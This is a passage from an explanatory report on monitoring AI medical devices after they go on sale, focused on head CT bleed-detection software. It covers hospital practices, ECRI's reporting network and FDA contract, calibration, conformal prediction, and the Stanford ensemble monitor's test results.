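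Even so, the yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, too large an increase to dismiss without knowing how much use grew. The increase justified an investigation, but it doesn't show that the AI was at fault. A navigation system can give a wrong position because of its sensors, its setup or an error in matching the patient to the scan, even if the AI works correctly. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the system's logs from the operations and, ideally, error rates for the same hardware with and without the AI function.

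### What makers, hospitals and the FDA can each see

The information needed to recognize a failure is usually spread across organizations.

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Complaints from all its customers, its own test results, the version each hospital runs | Patients' final diagnoses and outcomes, unless hospitals share them |
| Hospital | Its own scans, alerts, radiology reports and outcomes | How the model works, or how it performs at other hospitals |
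| FDA | Premarket evidence, reports on every device, company records during an inspection | How often hospitals use a device, and the errors that no one reports |

The hospital is in the best position to discover that an individual output was wrong. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, six in the United States and ten in Europe, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring their AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation and not yet in regular clinical use.

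The most common method among the 16 was to go back and compare the AI's results with radiology reports by hand. Much of their experience with this came from evaluations before deployment. Only one radiologist described using language-processing software to make the comparison at scale. Others let colleagues flag errors through a form, a separate worklist, or a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One interviewee objected that the button's results depend on who bothers to press it, and that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". A hospital can learn from errors collected this way but can't calculate sensitivity from them.

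Lack of time and money was the most common complaint. One radiologist had done the work unpaid. Some hospitals restrict the patient data that a maker would need to help with monitoring, and some makers offer little help. One radiologist said the vendor had neither suggested a way to monitor its product nor set up a channel for feedback. The same radiologist wanted someone to define an "AI adverse event" because it was unclear what to report. The law has definitions, as the missed bleed illustrates, but a radiologist can't tell from them whether to report an ordinary wrong answer from an AI.

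Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is. Chow and colleagues chose people with experience or an interest in AI, so radiologists in general may monitor less than these did. The interviewer knew nine of them professionally and worked for a radiology AI company at the time. The researchers cite an earlier survey, from 2022, with similar results, in which 58% of the 185 respondents weren't comparing the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Both studies are old for such a fast-growing field, and more hospitals may have moved from trials to routine monitoring since then.

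The American College of Radiology has built three programs that could help with the practical side. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, describe how they fit together:

- **AI-LAB** lets a hospital evaluate a model on its own images.
- **Assess-AI**, the registry that compares AI results with radiology reports, tracks performance during use.
- **ARCH-AI** is a quality assurance program that covers how a radiology department acquires, uses, maintains and monitors AI.

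A registry can detect problems that one hospital can't. If the head CT software starts to miss bleeds on a new scanner model, each hospital may see only one or two extra misses, while a registry with 50 hospitals could record dozens. But Assess-AI would count the software's result for the woman with the thin bleed as correct unless someone amended the radiologist's report, because the report matched the software's result.

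Awais and Rehman suggest that departments without data scientists at least test the software on a representative set of local scans before using it, then track the number of alerts, how often radiologists override them, cases in which radiologists and the software disagree, and any change in scanners or protocols. They also suggest that hospitals review cases from existing safety meetings and peer review, where findings that both the radiologist and the software missed are most likely to turn up. Their article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence on how many failures this routine would catch, but the routine seems feasible for a department that already holds such meetings.

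Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that before health systems introduce a tool, they should decide who has the authority to act if they find a problem with it, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). They need people who can override the device at once, suspend it across a unit, and judge when it is safe to restart. Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human check offers much protection. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray, but it won't know how often those reviews catch a serious error unless it audits them.

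### ECRI's reporting network

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network, which dates from 1972, gives health care workers a free, confidential way to report problems with medical technology. ECRI's clinicians and engineers triage and investigate each report and tell the sender what they find. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations and informs the maker, health care providers and regulators.

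The network accepts cases that the federal rule leaves out. A radiologist who catches a missed bleed in time can report it to ECRI without deciding whether it was a malfunction, and ECRI can compare it with reports from other hospitals. The network also accepts reports about AI tools that aren't medical devices. Reporting to the network doesn't replace the legal duty to report, and ECRI tells hospitals to keep using the required channels.

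Along with the expansion, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. About 31% said they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

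These figures aren't error rates, because ECRI doesn't know how many outputs the respondents or their colleagues saw. The tools they encountered most often were programs that write clinical notes from recorded conversations, followed by decision support in electronic records and chatbots, many of which the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. The most telling result may be that 35% were unsure whether they had seen a safety problem, since their job is to know about such problems.

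Voluntary reporting has the same weakness as the federal rule because someone must recognize an error before reporting it. The number of reports also depends on how widely hospitals use a product and how diligent their staff are, so the network is better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA has hired ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices and collect evidence that doesn't depend on individual complaints. Schabacker mentioned the contract on November 18, and ECRI (2026) announced it on December 3.

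*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes the plan most fully. The FDA's device center has commissioned a nationwide system to track how AI performs in clinical use and to find performance drift and integration problems before they harm patients. Hospitals will take part through a Clinical AI Advisory Group, which ECRI is recruiting until March 2027. ECRI will analyze 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports.

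Schabacker's own description was more modest. As Health Data Management reported it, ECRI will work with hospitals to develop a framework for evaluating devices over time in clinical use. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. A framework is a method for measuring performance. A national surveillance system would apply that method to many products at many sites, and hospitals hoping for such a system may at first get only the framework. If ECRI starts collecting data only after recruitment closes, it won't have a full year's worth until spring 2028.

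To produce useful results, ECRI will need a reference standard for each type of device and enough cases to report results by scanner and patient group. The results will also depend on which hospitals take part. Those that volunteer for an advisory group probably have more staff and better data than most, and a device may perform worse at hospitals with fewer staff and poorer data.

The contract creates no new duty for makers or hospitals. Yesil describes it as building infrastructure rather than immediate enforcement. If a dashboard showed that the head CT software was missing 20% of bleeds at several sites, the FDA would have to rely on its existing powers to respond, for example by asking the maker for five-day reports or pressing it to correct the product. The maker might already have a duty to report once it learned of the finding.

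### Who should pay for the search

The American Hospital Association wants makers to bear most of the responsibility for monitoring. It argues that they must ensure the continuing integrity of the products they sell, partly because hospitals often can't see how a model reaches its results. It wants the FDA to set monitoring standards that include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a requirement to inform users.

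The device industry has been less eager for new rules. In 2024 its trade association, AdvaMed, told Congress that the FDA's authority over AI devices was already "flexible and robust enough", MedTech Dive reported. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, counts the growing burden of postmarket surveillance among the costs that may keep new companies out and concentrate the market. A start-up may have only one product to cover the cost of a monitoring department, which a large company can spread over dozens.

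The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed generally thought makers and hospitals should share responsibility, though several put more of it on hospitals because hospitals owe patients a duty of care. One didn't want companies to "mark their own homework". Two thought hospitals deserve compensation for giving performance data to private companies, perhaps through payment, a discount or paid research time.

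Small hospitals are the least able to take on monitoring, because much of its cost is the same whatever a hospital's size. Suppose the staff and software to monitor one device cost $50,000 a year. A hospital with 12,000 head CTs a year would pay about $4 a scan, and one with 1,200 would pay about $42. The smaller hospital would also need more than two years to collect enough bleeds for a useful measurement of sensitivity. According to the American Hospital Association, many of the hospitals without staff for this work have not adopted AI tools at all. The association asks federal agencies to consider training, technical assistance and possibly grants.

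A rule that every hospital must monitor its own devices would therefore either keep AI out of small hospitals or produce figures too imprecise to use. Requiring makers to do the monitoring would work better for small hospitals. Hospitals would probably still bear some of the cost, because makers have often passed FDA application fees on through higher prices, as the association itself notes. But a maker can spread the cost over all its customers, and if it charges by the scan, a small hospital pays in proportion to its use.

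Makers can't look for failures alone, because the diagnoses and outcomes are in hospital records and makers have a commercial interest in favorable results. An independent registry that makers help to fund would address both problems, as long as they don't control what it publishes. It could pool cases from small hospitals and spare start-ups the cost of building their own systems. Hospitals would still have to send data and investigate local failures, and some would need public money to do this.

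## What case-level risk means and how far it can be known

A radiologist looking at an unflagged scan would like to know how likely it is that the software has missed a bleed in this patient, and how badly a miss would hurt this patient. Case-level risk combines the two. It is the probability that the device is wrong about a particular patient, weighed by the harm the error would do:

case-level risk = probability of an error in this case × expected harm if the error occurs

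The expected harm allows for the chance that someone catches the error in time.

A device's average accuracy is a poor measure of the probability of an error in one case. Suppose the head CT software is right on 98% of easy scans and 68% of hard ones, and one scan in ten is hard. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95%.

| | Scans | Errors | Chance of an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
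| Easy | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Hard | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

In this example, the chance of an error is 2% for each of the 900 easy scans and 32% for each of the 100 hard ones, so no patient has the average 5% chance. The hard scans account for 32 of the 50 errors, so a radiologist who could recognize them would find most of the errors by rechecking only 100 of the 1,000 scans. But the hospital would measure the same 95% accuracy if every scan had a 5% chance of an error, so it can't tell from the overall figure whether there is a hard group to look for.

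Two patients can also have the same chance of an error but very different risks of harm. Suppose each has an unflagged scan with a 4% chance of a missed bleed. The first takes a blood thinner, so a bleed could grow quickly, and a miss would kill or permanently disable 30% of patients like this one. The second will have another scan in six hours, so a miss would kill or permanently disable 5% of similar patients. The first patient's risk of death or permanent disability from a miss is therefore 1.2%, six times the second patient's 0.2%.

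Risk also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At the hospital in the earlier example where 5% of patients have a bleed, 68% of alerts are false, but only about 0.6% of unflagged scans contain a bleed. If a missed bleed does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, an unflagged scan carries about four times the risk of a flagged one, even though the software is far more likely to be right about the unflagged scan. Choosing the figure of 500 requires a judgment about values as well as medicine.

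### Measures that are easy to mistake for it

Several other measures sound like case-level risk but answer different questions.

| Measure | Question it answers | Why it isn't case-level risk |
|---|---|---|
| Device-level performance | How often is the software right over many scans? | It averages easy and hard scans |
| Device risk assessment | Which hazards could the software create across all its patients, and are the controls adequate? | The maker completes it without knowing this patient |
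| Confidence score | How strongly does the model favor its answer? | The score may not match how often such answers are right, and it ignores harm |
| Unfamiliarity of the input | How different is this scan from the training scans? | An unusual scan can be easy, and an ordinary-looking one can be hard |

A check for low confidence can miss an error just as a check for unusual images can. If a scan with a thin bleed looks otherwise ordinary, the model may give "no bleed" a score of 0.97.

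Consistent output can mislead in the same way. In a repeatability study, testers measure the same patient several times to see how much the output varies. Software that misses the same thin bleed on five scans in a row is perfectly repeatable. The FDA notes in its 2025 draft guidance that such studies don't measure the reference standard, so they can't show whether the output is correct.

### What the FDA has said about individual cases

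Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University's radiology department, describe the FDA's policy as going further than this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They write that the FDA has proposed a lifecycle approach requiring continuous monitoring after deployment and "critical risk assessments for individual cases across AI systems". If that were right, makers would have to prepare for a large new task.

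The source they cite is Tazbaz and Nicol's FDA blog post, *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*. It predates the draft guidance, since Axendia's *FDA Proposes AI Lifecycle Management Framework* (2024) described it in August 2024. The two FDA officials map the phases of ordinary software development, including monitoring after deployment, onto AI, with particular attention to generative AI. They invite readers to use the result when developing standards. They set no requirements and don't mention risk assessments for individual cases.

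The draft guidance doesn't support the claim either, though several passages come close:

- The FDA says information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs helps its reviewers interpret them. It suggests repeatability studies as one source.
- It recommends that the public summary describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions". The maker writes this summary before sale, so it can describe the device's predictions only in general.
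- It wants the labeling to explain any extra metric that appears with an output. A maker that displays a confidence figure should therefore explain it, but the FDA doesn't ask makers to display one.
- In the fictional Disease X example, the software checks each ECG and shows an error message if the recording fails. This is a judgment about a single case, but it concerns the quality of the recording and not whether the answer is right.

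The draft therefore supports the narrower claim that the FDA recommends that makers study and describe how uncertain their devices' outputs are. A maker could add a check on each case to control a risk, but would then have to show reviewers that the check works. "Requiring" is also too strong, because neither the draft nor the blog post is binding. In *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, FDA officials likewise recommend recurrent local monitoring after sale, which means measuring a device's performance at each hospital over many patients.

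The Stanford group's later description matches the documents more closely. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) say only that regulators have moved toward continuous oversight from design through use. They add that there are few guidelines on how to communicate a model's confidence in real time.

### The argument for checking each case

Case-level monitoring may be a good idea even though the FDA hasn't proposed it. Some premises of the argument for it are much better supported than others.

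Software's average accuracy doesn't show which cases it gets wrong. The table of easy and hard scans shows how this can happen. These errors usually do little harm because a radiologist reads every head CT regardless of what the software does, but the woman with the thin bleed went home because the software and the radiologist both missed it.

The argument also assumes that **clinicians can't easily tell which outputs to trust**. According to Fang and colleagues, doctors who don't know when to trust a tool have to verify every result, which takes up much of the time it was supposed to save. The FDA raises a similar concern in its draft. The assumption is weaker for bleed detection than for sepsis prediction, where a clinician can't see the answer in an image. A radiologist looking for a bleed has the scan, the patient's history and often earlier images, and someone who reads the whole scan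 carefully doesn't need a warning about the software.

Next, **some signal must separate likely errors from likely correct answers before anyone knows the truth**. The Stanford team's signal is whether five other models agree with the software. Those models may make errors on the same scans, and Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about cases in which every model agrees on a wrong answer, because the agreement could give a clinician false confidence. Any signal that comes from the image alone has some version of this problem, since a barely visible bleed is hard for any model to detect.

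**The warnings must also be right often enough to deserve attention.** Suppose a monitoring system warns about 80% of the software's errors and, by mistake, about 10% of its correct answers. The value of its warnings depends on how good the software already is:

| Software's error rate | Errors per 1,000 scans | Justified warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings justified |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
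| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

When software makes fewer errors, a warning that it has made one is less likely to be correct, just as an alert for a bleed is less likely to be correct where few patients have one. The warnings may still be useful, because a radiologist might gladly reread 13 scans to find one dangerous miss. To judge a monitoring system, a hospital therefore needs to know how often the software it monitors makes errors and how much harm they do.

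Finally, **clinicians must respond to the warnings in a way that helps patients**. A warning doesn't help if the radiologist looks again and still doesn't see the bleed. The system is also meant to save time on scans it doesn't flag, but radiologists might read those scans less carefully and make more errors. Only studies of clinicians can show how large these effects are.

### One outcome can't test a probability

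Suppose a monitoring system estimates a 10% chance that the software is wrong about a scan, and the software turns out to be wrong. The estimate could still be right, because errors should occur in one in ten such cases. A correct result wouldn't have confirmed the estimate either. A single outcome can refute a stated probability only if the probability was 0% or 100%.

Testing the claim takes many cases. Among 100 scans that each have a 10% chance of an error, the number of errors will be between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. A count of 12 would be consistent with a true rate of 8%, 10% or 15%. Even a clear result would give only the average risk across the 100 scans. If half of them had no chance of an error and the other half had a 20% chance, the expected count would still be 10.

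There may not be one correct probability of error for each scan. The patient either has a bleed or doesn't, and the software has already produced its result, so someone who knew everything would put the chance of an error at 0% or 100%. Any figure in between depends on the information used to make the estimate, so two competent estimators with different information can give different figures for the same scan without either making a mistake.

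### Which patients to compare with

An estimate of one patient's risk comes from the results of other patients, so it depends on which patients are included. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

Fang and colleagues report how common bleeds were in 8,935 head CT studies at their institution between July and November 2024. The table combines their figures with the example software's sensitivity and specificity, assuming both are 90% everywhere.

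| Comparison group | Share with a bleed | Chance that an alert is false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inpatients | 34.8% | 17% |
| Outpatients | 9.1% | 53% |
| Emergency patients | 6.5% | 61% |
| All patients | 16.7% | 36% |

An alert about an emergency patient has a 61% chance of being false if the hospital bases the calculation on emergency patients, and 36% if it includes all patients. Both calculations are correct. The emergency figure is more relevant, but the share of emergency patients who have a bleed can differ between hospitals. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that 62.7% of the patients studied at one emergency referral center had a bleed. An alert from the example software would be false about 6% of the time there.

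The FDA's Disease X example raises the same problem within one device. Suppose the software flags a patient over 79 at hospital B whose ECG came from machine C. In the FDA's invented results, the chance that the flag is wrong is 47% for patients of that age, 49% for that hospital and 42% for that machine. The example gives no result for patients in all three groups.

A patient's risk can be estimated from the software's error rate in similar patients, but the comparison group shrinks quickly as the match gets closer. Suppose a hospital looks for earlier patients over 75 who took a blood thinner, moved during the scan and were on the same scanner, and finds eight. If the software was wrong about one of them, the estimated error rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 47%, which is too wide to be useful. Broadening the group would make the estimate more precise, but the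 added patients may not resemble the one being assessed.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

Many models produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. Whether it can be used as one depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its scores match observed frequencies.

A maker can calibrate a model after training by running it on scans it hasn't seen, grouping them by score and counting the bleeds in each group. If only 70% of the scans with scores near 0.9 have a bleed, the software can display 70% for such scans. This corrects the numbers without making the model better at distinguishing patients who have a bleed from those who don't.

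Calibration over all patients also allows large errors within a group:

| Scans given an 80% probability | Number | Bleeds | Observed frequency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newer scanners | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Older scanners | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The model passes the overall test exactly, but the 80% figure is inaccurate for patients on either type of scanner. On older scanners, a "bleed" answer is wrong 35% of the time, rather than the 20% that figure implies.

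The maker could calibrate separately by scanner model, age, sex and clinical setting, but five scanner models, four age bands, two sexes and three settings make 120 combinations. If the maker had 12,000 scans with a reference standard, each combination would have 100 scans on average. At a prevalence of 5%, about five of those would show a bleed, which is too few for calibration.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

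Conformal prediction is a statistical method that avoids some of these difficulties. Instead of giving a probability, it gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. It works with any model, including one whose scores are badly calibrated. In the common version, called split conformal prediction, the maker of the head CT software would do the following to get a 95% guarantee:

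1. Train the model, and set aside 999 other scans for which the correct answer is known. These are the calibration scans.
2. Give each calibration scan an error score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gave "bleed" 90% and there was a bleed, the score is 0.10. If there was no bleed, it is 0.90.
3. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th as the threshold. In general, with *n* scans and a permitted miss rate of α, it is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
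4. For a new scan, calculate the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct, and keep every answer at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70. The software then keeps every answer to which the model gives at least a 30% probability:

| Model's probability of a bleed | Set of answers |
|---:|---|
| 97% | Bleed |
| 45% | Bleed or no bleed |
| 4% | No bleed |

The guarantee follows from how the error scores rank. The correct answer for the new scan also has an error score. If the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration scans, that score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 950 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces "bleed or no bleed" more often. The guarantee can fail when the scanner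 or the patients change, because the new scans then no longer come from the same source as the calibration scans.

The method can also give a range for a measurement. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. To produce such a range, the maker would calculate how far the model's predictions were from the true values for the calibration patients, find a margin wide enough to cover 95% of those errors, and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction.

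### What the 95% allows

The 95% is an average over all patients, including those for whom the software gives both answers, "bleed" and "no bleed", and so can't be wrong. Suppose it gives both answers for 200 of 1,000 scans and a single answer for the other 800, and it is wrong on 50 scans. The overall error rate is 5%, which meets the guarantee, but all 50 errors are among the single answers, so a radiologist who sees a single answer faces an error rate of about 6%.

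A much larger gap can open between groups of patients. If the sets contain the correct answer for every patient in the easier nine-tenths and for only half of those in the hardest tenth, the overall coverage is:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

Under a 95% guarantee, up to half the sets can be wrong in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, because the 5% of patients with wrong sets could all be in that group. The error rate can be even higher in smaller groups. At the hospital where 5% of patients have a bleed, a program that always answered "no bleed" would be right for 95% of patients and miss every bleed. In the blood pressure example, Barber and colleagues note that the doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else.

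The maker could prevent the "no bleed" failure by calibrating separately on scans with and without bleeds. The software would then include "bleed" in the set for at least 95% of patients who have one, but thin bleeds could still account for nearly all the misses.

### Why no method can promise this for every individual

Patients would want a stronger guarantee, one that holds for each of them. In the notation of Barber and colleagues, it would be:

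P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α

Here *X* is all the patient information available to the model, *Y* is the true answer and *C*(*X*) is the set or range the method gives. For a patient with particular features *x*, that set or range would have to contain the true answer with at least the stated probability. This would have to hold for almost every *x* and for every possible relation between features and outcomes, because the method makes no assumptions about that relation.

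No useful method can do this with a finite amount of data. For a numerical prediction such as a fall in blood pressure, any method that provides this guarantee must give ranges that are infinitely long on average for almost every patient, except those whose exact features are shared by many others. Such matches could happen with sex and blood type but not with CT scans. Barber and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states more generally that such a method has to produce a trivial prediction set. For the head CT software, that would mean answering "bleed or no bleed" for nearly everyone.

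The reason is related to the problem of comparison groups. No earlier patient had exactly this scan, so the method has to learn from patients with similar ones. Their results are informative only if similar scans tend to have similar answers, and a method without assumptions can't rely on that. It has to allow for this patient being an exception, so the only set guaranteed to contain the right answer is one that includes every possible answer.

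Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani then asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. Their version requires 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Then only 0.5% of patients get a range that misses the true value, and even if all of them belong to the same tenth, the miss rate there is 5%. The four statisticians proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude one on the average length of its ranges.

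The software's answers quickly become less informative as the groups to be protected get smaller. With 999 calibration scans, a 99.5% target moves the threshold from the 950th score to the 995th, and many more scans get both answers. To protect every group as small as one patient in a hundred, the maker would need 99.95% coverage overall, which requires the 1,000th of 999 scores. Because that score doesn't exist, the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the software answers "bleed or no bleed" for every scan.

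The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that estimates for individuals are always bad. If similar patients have similar outcomes, a method's coverage for each patient can approach the right level as the data grow. But a hospital can't fully verify this assumption, and it is harder to defend for medical images, because a scan with a thin bleed may differ from a normal one in only a few pixels.

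### Guarantees that remain possible

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe three goals that a method can't meet all at once: making no assumptions, being valid with a limited amount of data, and covering each individual. Ordinary conformal prediction gives up the third. Their method keeps the first two and replaces the third with coverage of groups that the user names in advance.

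For groups that don't overlap, an older method calibrates each one separately. The maker of the head CT software could set aside 199 blurred scans and use their 190th-lowest error score as the threshold for blurred scans. It would probably be higher than the threshold for sharp scans, so more blurred scans would get both answers. The software would make fewer confident errors about blurred scans, but the radiologist would get less help with them.

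Real patients belong to several groups at once, such as women, people over 75 and people on a particular scanner. The method of Gibbs and colleagues covers all the named groups together, even when they overlap. In its basic form, coverage in each group is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) ÷ [(*n* + 1) × (group's share of patients)]

With 20 groups and 4,999 calibration scans, a group with a tenth of the patients would get between 95% and 99% coverage. A group with a hundredth of the patients would still get at least 95%, but perhaps only because the software gives both answers for most of them. The upper limit for that group exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. A randomized version of the method gets exactly 95% coverage in every group.

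The same approach can protect against changes in the mix of patients, such as a rise in the share over 75, if the maker specifies the possible changes beforehand. For a very broad class of changes, the method can't guarantee 95% coverage, but it can estimate what coverage users should expect. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the user must know precisely what changes to expect, and that the stronger guarantee may make the sets too large to be useful.

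Barber and colleagues offer another compromise, which guarantees coverage on average among patients similar to the one in question, with similarity defined in advance. They show that a modified form of split conformal prediction can do this. How much wider the prediction sets become depends on how complex the collection of groups of similar patients is, so a few simple groups widen them much less than every group anyone could describe.

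All these methods depend on someone choosing the right groups. To warn about a single scan, a person or program must be able to recognize which group it belongs to before knowing the answer. That is possible for blurred scans but not for scans with thin bleeds, because anyone who knew that a scan belonged to that group would already have found the bleed.

A display that identifies its comparison group would therefore be less misleading than one that reads "97% confident". It might show that 12 of 400 earlier unflagged scans with similar blur turned out to contain a bleed. The radiologist could then see that the 3% comes from other patients, judge whether this patient resembles them, and consider information the software may not have, such as whether the patient takes a blood thinner.

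## Estimating case-level risk with a second set of models

Sorting scans by blur or scanner gives only a rough idea of the risk in one case. Finer methods estimate how uncertain a model is about each input, but most need information that makers rarely share, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data or its internal outputs.

| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | What it needs |
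|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | Converts the model's score into the frequency with which such answers are right | The score for each scan |
| Bayesian neural network | Gives each weight a range of plausible values and measures how much the answer varies across them | Control over how the model is built |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random parts of the network, runs the same scan many times and compares the answers | The network itself |
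| Deep ensemble | Trains several versions of one model from different random starting points and compares their answers | The training data and the model's design |

*Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) compared the products in 436 emergency patients in Seoul. Three of the four, all FDA-authorized, gave a probability as well as a yes-or-no answer. A hospital with such a product could calibrate the probabilities on its own scans. Fang and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they describe all FDA-cleared radiology AI in clinical use as a "black box" and write that no technique exists for monitoring such products in real time.

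One study of bleed-detection products used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 for a bleed, 0 for none). Lower is better. The best product scored 0.02, while another scored 0.15 to 0.16 across types of bleed. That is worse than the score of about 0.11 that a program would have gotten by giving every patient the same 12% probability, the share who had a bleed. RSNA's *Detection of Acute or Subacute Hemorrhage on Noncontrast CT Head Scans* describes a bleed detector with built-in confidence scores and warns that the scores depend partly on the size of the bleed and need calibration across centers.

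### How the Ensembled Monitoring Model works

The Stanford team runs other models alongside the commercial product without examining the product's internals. Its Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) consists of five neural networks that the team trained separately to detect bleeding on head CT. The product (the primary model) and the five networks analyze each new scan in parallel, and each produces a yes-or-no result. The agreement score is the share of the five networks whose result matches the product's, so it ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%.

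According to Carey in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, the score determines a confidence level, which the radiologist sees as green, yellow or red.

| Product's answer | Green (increased confidence) | Yellow (similar confidence) | Red (decreased confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

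Green means the radiologist can rely on the product's answer more than usual, and yellow means the answer is about as reliable as usual. After a red warning, the radiologist might disregard the product and read the scan conventionally, with extra care.

The rule for "no bleed" answers is stricter because most scans have no bleed and the product is usually right about them, so a looser rule would produce many false alarms. When the team also marked cases red when one or two networks agreed with "no bleed", unnecessary reviews increased.

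### The test on 2,919 scans

Fang and colleagues tested EMM on 2,919 head CT studies from Stanford, of which 1,315 (45%) showed a bleed. The primary model was an unnamed FDA-cleared product, and monitoring an open-source model gave similar results. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on October 16, 2025. The detailed figures come from the preprint and agree with the main results Carey reports from the published version.

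| | Product correct | Product missed a bleed | Product gave a false alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 117 | 21 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 415 | 39 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 532 | 60 | 2,919 |

All five networks agreed with the product's wrong answer in 138 cases (117 + 21). The preprint calls this a small percentage and reports it as 4% of cases, though it is closer to 5%. The number of errors is a better denominator, because a monitor is meant to catch errors. The product was wrong on 592 scans (454 + 138), so all five networks agreed with 23% of its errors (138 ÷ 592).

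The preprint doesn't separate missed bleeds from false alerts in this way. It divides the cases into "ICH positive" and "ICH negative" (ICH is intracranial hemorrhage), and these labels appear to refer to the product's answers, not to whether the patient had a bleed. The two groups contain 843 and 2,076 scans, while 1,315 patients had a bleed and 1,604 did not. Reading the labels as the product's answers makes the counts match the true totals exactly. On that reading, the product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60%, and 117 of the 138 silent errors were missed bleeds, the more dangerous kind of error.

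Agreement among the networks is still informative. If 5% of patients had a bleed, about 2.2% of this product's "no bleed" answers would be wrong, compared with about 0.9% of those that all five networks supported.

### Accuracy gains and false alarms

To see how EMM would work where bleeds are less common, the team resampled its data to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. It assumed that radiologists would correct every error that received a red warning, and calculated how much more accurate the product's answers would become. The gains are relative, so a rise from 46% to 63% counts as 38%. A false alarm is a red warning about a correct answer.

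The gains and false-alarm rates in the table below come from the preprint. The last two columns convert them into numbers of scans, using the product's sensitivity and specificity.

| Product's answer | Prevalence | Accuracy before | Relative gain | False-alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bleed | 30% | 87% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
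| Bleed | 15% | 74% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| Bleed | 5% | 46% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| No bleed | 30% | 85% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleed | 15% | 93% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleed | 5% | 98% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

EMM works best on alerts in places where few patients have a bleed. At 5% prevalence, more than half of the product's alerts are false, and EMM flags about a third of the false alerts and very few of the correct ones.

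For "no bleed" answers, the preprint's wording doesn't match its figures. It reports a net benefit only at 30% prevalence, but explains that at 15% and 5% the burden of false alarms "did not exceed the relative accuracy gains". At 5%, the false-alarm rate of 1.4% did exceed the gain of 0.41%. The wording may be reversed, but the opposite claim would be wrong at 15%, where the gain of 1.4% was slightly larger than the false-alarm rate of 1.3%. Fang and colleagues' 2026 policy brief says more clearly that false alarms often outweigh the improvement at low prevalence.

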